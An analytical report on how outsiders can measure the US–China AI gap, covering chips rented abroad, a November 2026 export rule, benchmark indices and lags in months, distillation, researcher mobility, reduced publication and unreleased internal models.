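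ChinaTalk reached its central figure of about 1 million by adding up known projects and scaling up the total to account for undiscovered ones. The largest single uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. Adding ChinaTalk's central figure to the 1.9 million H100e inside China gives about 2.9 million, or 13% of the world stock. The low ends of the two intervals add up to 10%, and the high ends to 21%.

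Recent news reports take their figures for 2026 and 2027 from an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress. According to 정, the study estimates that Chinese companies will have access to 4.6 million H100e by the end of 2026, with about 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled, or roughly 1 million H100e from each source. If earlier trends had continued, the total would have reached 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million from rented chips. Авдеев (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, adds that chips designed in the United States would have provided about 65% of the 2027 total.

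### What Chinese companies can do with rented chips

Chinese developers can probably use rented chips in foreign data centers for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this on the grounds that signals take too long to travel between China and the data center, but the chips can exchange their data within one building. The engineers only need to send in the training data and collect the finished model.

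In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train their models abroad and serve them at home. In July 2026, a White House official said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. This remains an allegation, but the method is technically plausible.

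A count of the chips inside China can therefore be accurate and still miss the ones that trained a leading Chinese model. A chip in Malaysia that an American cloud company owns and ByteDance uses could be counted under Malaysia in customs records, the United States in an ownership database, and China in a list of users. Nvidia's accounts could add a fourth country, because they report sales by billing address. About 22% of its revenue is billed to Singapore, but more than 99% of the chips billed there end up elsewhere, according to Caijing.

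### The November 2026 rule

The United States has now restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centers. The Commerce Department began reviewing the practice in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). On November 19, its Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A foreign data center now needs a license to receive advanced American chips if it supplies significant computing capacity to companies based in China. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, 정 reports, and existing providers have until February 2027 to get a license or stop.

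The rule took effect the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned companies. Its limit on renting exempts recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

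The Institute for Progress's forecast of 2.8 million rented H100e in 2027 is probably now too high, because it assumed that past trends would continue. Nvidia has reportedly already told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign chips.

The rule could also widen the gap between what Washington knows and what the public knows. Data centers must identify their Chinese users, and these records would give American officials much better figures than King or ChinaTalk had. Outside analysts could end up with worse figures than before. They have relied on announcements, tender documents and earnings calls, which exist because renting was legal. Chinese companies that keep renting without a license will have reason to hide it by using shell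 companies, and analysts would then have to guess a detection rate for rented chips too.

Rented chips would also be a problem for an agreement that limited each country's compute, because inspectors who counted every chip in China would miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

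## What do benchmark results and released models show?

Chip counts measure the computing resources a country's developers have, and released models are the best public evidence of what they have done with them, because anyone can give a Chinese and an American model the same tasks and compare the results. A benchmark is a standard set of such tasks. During most of 2026, evaluators who expressed the gap in time put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. These estimates depend heavily on the tasks used and exclude models that developers have not released.

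### What a released model gives away

Most leading American models are closed, so they run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. A rival can pay to send questions to a closed model and measure how good, fast and expensive the answers are, but the rival can't see the model's size or design. The developer can also record the rival's questions and close its account.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them privately. The US government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this with GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the center ran the model on its own cloud servers and sent no questions to Z.ai's servers. Z.ai therefore could not see what CAISI was testing.

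The downloaded files also show how a model is designed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a model containing many small networks ("experts"), only a few of which process any one token (a word or part of a word). SemiAnalysis found in the published files that K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, so about 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 896 = 50 billion are active at a time. The true number is somewhat higher because some parts of the model process every token.

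An analyst who knows the active parameters can estimate the training compute. For standard designs:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from 2025, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. With 36 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

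6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This matches the figure that Epoch AI lists for the model. The weights don't contain the number of tokens, so an outsider normally has to take it from the developer's technical report. If a developer had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the estimate would be half the true figure. The formula also omits failed runs and experiments.

A training run of 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations is small by 2026 standards. The 81,000 H100e at Horinger could complete it in about 50 hours at a third of their rated 16-bit speed, if Huawei could get all of them to work together. Training runs of this size account for very little of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China. The rest is presumably used to serve customers, run experiments or train larger models, or sits idle.

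Epoch AI can estimate training compute with some confidence for most of the Chinese open-weight models in its table. It lists training compute as unknown for most closed American models, and it calls its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 speculative. Because Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the US government can learn more from public sources about Chinese models than the Chinese government can learn about American ones.

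### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

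A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and one with 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

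Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

The formula also shows why easy tests stop being informative. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record capability score of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It should score 99.8% on ARC-AGI, while a model ten points weaker should score 98.0%. A model at 150 should score 47 percentage points higher than a model at 140. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

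### From points to months

To convert a gap in scores into time, an analyst can divide it by the pace of the frontier, meaning the best released models at any given moment:

Lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per year

At the end of 2025, the best American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154. Four Chinese models released between July and December all scored about 145. The frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 9-point gap equaled 7.7 months of progress. That is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

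The gap in points had grown fast. In July 2025 the best Chinese model, a version of Qwen3-235B, was only about two points behind Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that month. Epoch speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times its figure for Qwen3. If that's roughly right, xAI's much greater compute gave it only a very small lead on the index.

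The frontier sped up in 2026, which made converting points to months less reliable. The top score rose 20 points in the year to November, from 154 to 174. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been 8 points and four months behind the closed frontier since January. That implies a pace of 24 points a year. At the older pace of 14 points a year, the same gap would have equaled almost seven months.

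The choice of rate matters more for a larger gap. Suppose a Chinese model had scored 158 in November 2026, 16 points below Fable 5.2. It would be almost 14 months behind if scores rise by 14 points a year, and less than ten months behind if they rise by 20. Another method is to look up when an American model reached the same score. GPT-5.5 was at about 158 and already available for testing in April, so the lag would be at least seven months.

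The lag in months can shrink while the gap in points stays the same. A four-month lag when scores rise 24 points a year and a seven-month lag when they rise 14 points a year both amount to about 8 points. Officials need the lag in months to estimate how soon China will have a certain ability, and the gap in points to judge how different the models are today.

### Estimates of the gap in 2026

CAISI uses a method much like Epoch's but runs the tests itself. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). Two months later, it found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

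Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. The four-month estimate came from narrow tasks and the seven-month estimate from simulated multi-step attacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, with the closed frontier.

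Other evaluators express the gap as a difference in scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites gaps of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index and about 3% from Bloomberg Intelligence. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, 18 points behind Fable 5.2 on December 8.

| Month in 2026 | Evaluator | What it compared | Gap |
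|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford, in China Daily | Top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
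| October | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Top American and Chinese models | About 3% |
| December | Artificial Analysis, in Huxiu | MiniMax-M4 and Fable 5.2 | 18 points |

The percentages are the hardest to interpret, because they depend on where the scale starts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale of its index arbitrary. At the end of 2025, the Chinese score of 145 was only 6% below the American 154, but that gap corresponded to a lag of more than seven months. On Artificial Analysis's scale, MiniMax-M4's 47 points are 28% below Fable 5.2's 65.

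The gap was much wider in December than in January, when it was only 4 points on the same index, but part of the change comes from the test. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of non-public questions to 60% and the weight of complex tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, to 55%. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index in July, so December's best Chinese score of 47 can't be on the same scale.

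Some of the widening is probably real. Huxiu reports that the best American score rose by 7 points in a little over a month while the best Chinese score rose by 1, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18.

Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. In the spring, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which also scored 15 points higher. Prices reflect profit margins as well as computing costs, but if Chinese models need more computing per task, China's chip shortage becomes a bigger handicap.

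### Disagreements between tests

A single figure in months hides large differences between tasks. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, range from a tie to a gap of 39 points:

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 90% | 96% |
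| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

CAISI's combined score puts GPT-5.5 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The mathematics test can't separate the two models because both score near the maximum, so an evaluator who relied on tests like this would conclude that China had caught up.

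Training on the test questions could also produce this pattern. Developers collect training data from the web, where public benchmarks circulate, so the answers may end up in a model's training data even if nobody intended it. Evaluators guard against this by keeping some questions private. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. But the gap is just as large on the hacking challenges as on PortBench, and those challenges are public. Harder and longer tasks may explain as much of the difference as leaked answers do.

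Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 had the same problem. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% that CAISI had measured for the older Opus 4.6.

Developers also choose which results to publish. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, put the lag at eight months. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot evidently didn't hide every unfavorable result, but it still chose the 35 tests.

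CAISI isn't neutral either, since it describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. A tester can make a rival's models look worse than they are by setting them up badly. GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used the prompt and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. The British institute and Epoch AI reached similar figures for cybersecurity, which makes it unlikely that American bias explains the gap.

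Evaluators can still disagree about the same model. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025). Epoch's index puts K2 Thinking 6.5 points above V3.1, a gap equal to more than five months of progress at the frontier's pace then. Benchmarks also vary in quality. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported on eight new benchmark reviews (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch had verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and could not judge the other four because too little information about them had been published.

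### Copying from a rival's model

A developer can also catch up through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

Distillation makes test scores harder to interpret. A high score still shows what a model can do, but it's weaker evidence that the developer could have reached that level first. A developer that depends on a rival's answers may also fall further behind if the rival cuts off access. Huxiu lists American measures against distillation, along with the chip embargo, among the reasons Chinese developers were struggling in late 2026.

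The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks copying from Claude clearly explains part of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it. K3 was also unusually large, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Allowing for K3's tendency to do better on benchmarks than in practice, thezvi doubts that it was much better than expected from a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The Decoder raised the possibility that copying also explains why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. The public versions of American models have safeguards that block many dangerous requests, so a developer copying them would have fewer good answers to train on. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because downloaded weights don't record where the training text came from, and outsiders can't inspect the account records where an American developer might see the copying.

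### The surprises of DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. R1, the model that caused the shock, was released on January 20. But DeepSeek had published V3, the model it built R1 on, almost four weeks earlier, and anyone could have downloaded and tested V3 then.

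Investors had ignored public evidence, but it's less clear that specialists had, since four weeks is a short time and V3 alone didn't show how well R1 would reason. Some experts in China had also misjudged the gap. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind afterward.

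Epoch's index supports neither figure. It shows that China's lag has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023. Epoch calculated the lag in hindsight, but many of the models and test scores were available at the time. On this evidence, people who followed the subject closely first thought China was much further behind than it was, then thought it had almost caught up.

Kimi K3 caused a similar shock in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027. K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web interfaces, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world. Axios (2026) went much further than these results in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*.

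A week after K3's release, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it trailed the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. thezvi notes that a preliminary, unofficial calculation put K3's score on Epoch's index exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

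## What do researchers' moves and publications show?

Test results show what a model can do, but not which country has the people to build the next one, so analysts also track where AI researchers study, work and publish. Researchers' careers are fairly easy to follow because they sign their papers and list their jobs online. These records show where skill is gathering, but they reveal little about what anyone has built, especially at companies that have stopped publishing.

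### Authors of leading conference papers

Most national comparisons use papers from NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, developed the usual method. For the 2019 conference, it picked 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and used LinkedIn and personal or university websites to find where all 675 authors had earned their degrees and where they worked. The method uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin, so someone who moved from China to the United States as a child and went to college there counts as American.

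MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for 2022. The Economist (2026) applied the method to 600 papers from the 2025 conference, written by almost 4,000 people. The workplace figures for the first two years come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment.

| Conference | First degree from China | Work at Chinese institutions | Work at American institutions |
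|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | about 50% | 37% | 32% |

The American share fell even though American research grew. NeurIPS accepted roughly 5,250 papers in 2025, nearly four times as many as in 2019. If a country's share of authors is a fair guide to its share of papers, American output rose from the equivalent of about 840 papers to 1,700, and Chinese output from about 160 to 1,900.

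China's lead in 2025 is also less certain than a sample of almost 4,000 suggests, because co-authors often work in the same country. If they always did, the sample would amount to 600 independent observations, and the 90% interval for China's five-point lead would run from about -1 to 11 points. Many papers have authors in several countries, so the true interval is narrower. The change since 2019 is far too large to be sampling error.

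Much of that change comes from Chinese graduates staying in China. The share of authors with a first degree from China who worked there rose from 37% in 2019 to 68% in 2025. At the 2019 rate, graduates of Chinese universities working in China would have made up about 18% of all authors in 2025 instead of 34%.

### Who stays in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to MacroPolo's 2019 sample to find out whether researchers already in the United States were leaving. The sample included 100 authors who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. The 90% interval for the share who stayed is about 81% to 92%.

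The Economist's figures seem to conflict with this. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. But Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group, many of whom had settled careers, while The Economist sampled a new group that included recent graduates. The new sample also leaves out anyone who has stopped publishing. A Chinese researcher who joins a secretive American company may therefore be missing from the sample, while one who becomes a professor in Beijing is still counted, so the 28% may overstate how many return.

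A few returnees can still matter a great deal, which the percentages don't show because they count every author equally. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, in 2023.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

A second method traces the careers of a single laboratory's researchers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They could trace the careers of 201, of whom 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. Only 49 had held an American research post, and 63% of those with American ties had spent just one year in the country.

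Their update for the Hoover Institution, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down slightly from 55.2% a year earlier. The share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on how many of the 85 authors with no known affiliation had purely Chinese careers.

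The studies rely on OpenAlex, a public database of research papers. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025), a study of American doctoral graduates, found that OpenAlex's institution labels are biased toward Western institutions and miss many foreign ones. Such errors could give a researcher who never left China an American affiliation, which would make DeepSeek look less homegrown than it is. Affiliations on papers also don't show that someone studied abroad if they published nothing there.

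The findings also depend on whether one counts degrees or affiliations. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. Yet Johnston and Zegart found that only ten of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers had exclusively Chinese affiliations. The two groups may not be the same, and a researcher can spend a year at a foreign university without earning a degree. Either way, the DeepSeek team whose model shocked American investors had mostly learned their skills in China.

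### Where skill gathers and what it produces

China leads in authors but not in notable models. Stanford HAI, the university institute that publishes the AI Index, reports that China leads in the number of publications and citations, while the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 to China's 35. American developers have far more compute, and many of their best researchers don't publish. The Economist says Chinese academics may have stronger reasons to present at NeurIPS, since promotion often depends on it.

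Job records cover some people whom conference papers miss. The British company Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1.

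Hires and departures are a slow, noisy signal of standing. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind accounted for 49% of research hires in 2022–23 and only 18.6% three years later, but Google still had the best released model at the end of 2025. The specialties of the people who move can be more informative. DeepMind has been losing expertise in language models and gaining it in robotics and machine learning for science, which gives some idea of where it is expanding.

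Public job records are less useful for comparing China with the United States. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps moves between employers in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, but not in China.

### Methods that move with people

Researchers' moves indicate national AI standing only when many people move, but even one person's move can spread important methods. An engineer who knows which training techniques failed can save a new employer months of experiments without copying any files.

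American laboratories often hire from each other. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These moves hardly change America's standing, because the researchers stay in the same country or work for American companies. But the moves spread each company's methods to more people, which makes the methods harder to keep from China.

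Outsiders can see that a researcher has moved, but not which methods the researcher took along. Zegart and Johnston call the return of researchers to China a key mechanism of strategic knowledge transfer. But their data cover careers, and much of what a visitor learns in a university laboratory is published anyway. Knowledge also goes out of date. A researcher who left an American university in 2019 could not have taken home the training methods of 2026. Recent employees of the leading companies are a more serious channel for transferring methods, and they are the group that NeurIPS samples capture worst.

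Criminal charges are weak evidence of theft. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile American indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation. But in January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors had charged Ding in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. The verdict establishes that Ding stole the information, but not whether any Chinese developer gained from it.

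### Less publication

Leading companies now publish less of what a rival could use. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. The estimated Chinese lag is also about six months, so Chinese developers may have found a method themselves by the time DeepMind's paper on it appears. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

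*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that AI companies and leading universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. Developers are also disclosing less about their models. Analytics Drift, a newsletter, reports that an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped disclosing the size of their training data.

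The companies may also want to limit what others publish about them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues searched for papers from all 317 AI startups that had reached a valuation of over $1 billion. They counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, as 许悦 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had produced five or more such papers, so a talent study based on publications would miss nearly all of its staff. The count leaves out blog posts and many technical reports, where companies increasingly announce their results.

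Chinese companies in the same study consistently published more than American ones, according to an article in Science quoted by Roughly Daily. American analysts can therefore read more about Chinese methods than Chinese analysts can about American methods. China's open-weight models give American analysts a similar advantage.

### Chinese limits on travel

China has been restricting foreign travel by top people in AI. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking top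 researchers to hand over their passports.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃馨慧 (2026), who summarizes the report in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that this is not a complete ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. Bloomberg's reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to its questions in May. Under a published rule in effect since September 15, Chinese authorities can also bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security", as AFP reports in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

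Such limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit senior Chinese researchers, and reduce the casual conferences conversations in which people learn what others are working on. They also make talent flow less informative. Until 2025, a Chinese researcher's decision to stay suggested that China offered good work. If the restrictions spread, a high stay rate could mean only that people were not allowed to leave. Bloomberg points out that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict.

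### What a sudden silence reveals

Secrecy can itself be revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, though Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

How much a silence reveals depends on how often researchers go quiet for other reasons:

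Odds of a breakthrough after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a breakthrough ÷ chance of silence without one)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has made a secret breakthrough, and a 90% chance that it would stop publishing on the subject if it had. The laboratory then stops publishing. If only 5% of laboratories without a breakthrough would do the same, the probability of a breakthrough rises to 67%. If 60% of them would, it rises to only 14%.

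The leading American companies now withhold so much for commercial reasons that one more missing paper means little. It would be more surprising if DeepSeek, which has published its methods regularly, suddenly stopped publishing, but that could also follow from a government order or a decision to sell closed models.

Flerov could draw a strong conclusion because a whole field stopped publishing at once and its leading scientists disappeared from the journals. An analyst today could combine publications with job records to look for a similar pattern, such as several specialists in one technique joining the same company and all ceasing to publish. A company can make this harder by applying the same embargo to all its sensitive work, so that the delayed papers don't reveal which result it most wants to hide.

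## What can a government or company still keep hidden?

A company that delays its papers can delay its models too, and outsiders can't benchmark a model until they can use it. Chip counts also don't show what the chips are doing. Evidence from 2026 puts rough limits on some of these unknowns, but almost none on others.

### Models that developers haven't released

More than two dozen people told Axios in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely, and some want to reserve future models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, and the worried ones have a reason to stress the models' power. But some public results support their claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an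 unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

The best measurements cover only Anthropic. From August to October 2026, the company gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, the benchmark scores of its unreleased models and the date when most employees could first use each one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared these models with Anthropic's public ones day by day from late February to late September. On average, the internal models were about 5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, uses a trend of 29 points a year for that index, so the lead in months is:

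12 × 5 ÷ 29 ≈ 2 months

Both are informal calculations from METR's published chart. The full delay between training and release is probably longer than two months, because a smaller team may use a model before most of the staff can.

A 5-point lead is also modest. If Anthropic's scale works like Epoch's, the internal model would score 74% on a puzzle set like ARC-AGI where the public model scored 50%. Either the gap has grown since September, or Axios's sources were describing abilities that the index measures poorly.

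No comparable figures exist for OpenAI, Google or any Chinese developer, though OpenAI has hinted at how much early access helps. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that staff had become so much more productive with the then-unreleased Astra model that the company moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was also promoting the product.

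### Why a longer delay makes benchmarks a worse guide

Public benchmarks compare what two countries have released, so the result depends on how long each country's developers wait:

Lag between released models = true lag − American delay + Chinese delay

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If American developers hold models back for two months and Chinese developers release theirs at once, the true lag is nine months. If American developers then started waiting six months, the lag between released models would shrink to three months, and China would seem to be catching up even though the true lag was still nine. A longer Chinese delay would make China seem to fall further behind.

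Delays in releasing models can also hide a change in the pace of progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the public and internal models together show a lasting acceleration.

As progress speeds up, the same release delay conceals more of it. A two-month delay conceals 2.3 points of progress when scores rise by 14 points a year and 4.8 points when they rise by 29. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the delay to grow as well, because preparing a model for the public requires safeguards, legal work and extra training, which divert effort from building the next model. The companies' replies to Axios also suggest longer delays. OpenAI said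 that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

AI researchers disagree about whether companies will release models capable of AI research, but more of them expect secrecy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that of 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected them to be released. Those who expected more openness cited the pressure to earn money, leaks by insiders and companies' habit of boasting. One participant predicted that companies would keep their strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained on its output. Outsiders who benchmarked the products would then learn little about the strongest model.

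The law doesn't always require companies to disclose their internal use of AI models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules, including California's SB 53, only partly cover it. The line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is vague enough that a company could use a model in its daily work without reporting it.

### Possible Chinese limits on releases

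China's open-weight models are among the best evidence outsiders have about the country's AI, and Beijing could cut off access to them. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 7, 2026 Reuters report that officials in Beijing were weighing limits on foreign use of the country's strongest models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 later that month with no sign of close official scrutiny.

Four ChinaTalk writers estimated what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Three gave a 10% to 20% chance that the state would keep it secret indefinitely, and the fourth gave a 45% chance. Two thought a staged release, first to ministries and trusted companies, was the most likely outcome, and another considered it as likely as an ordinary open release. These are personal judgments, but they suggest that a delay of several months is more likely than permanent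 secrecy.

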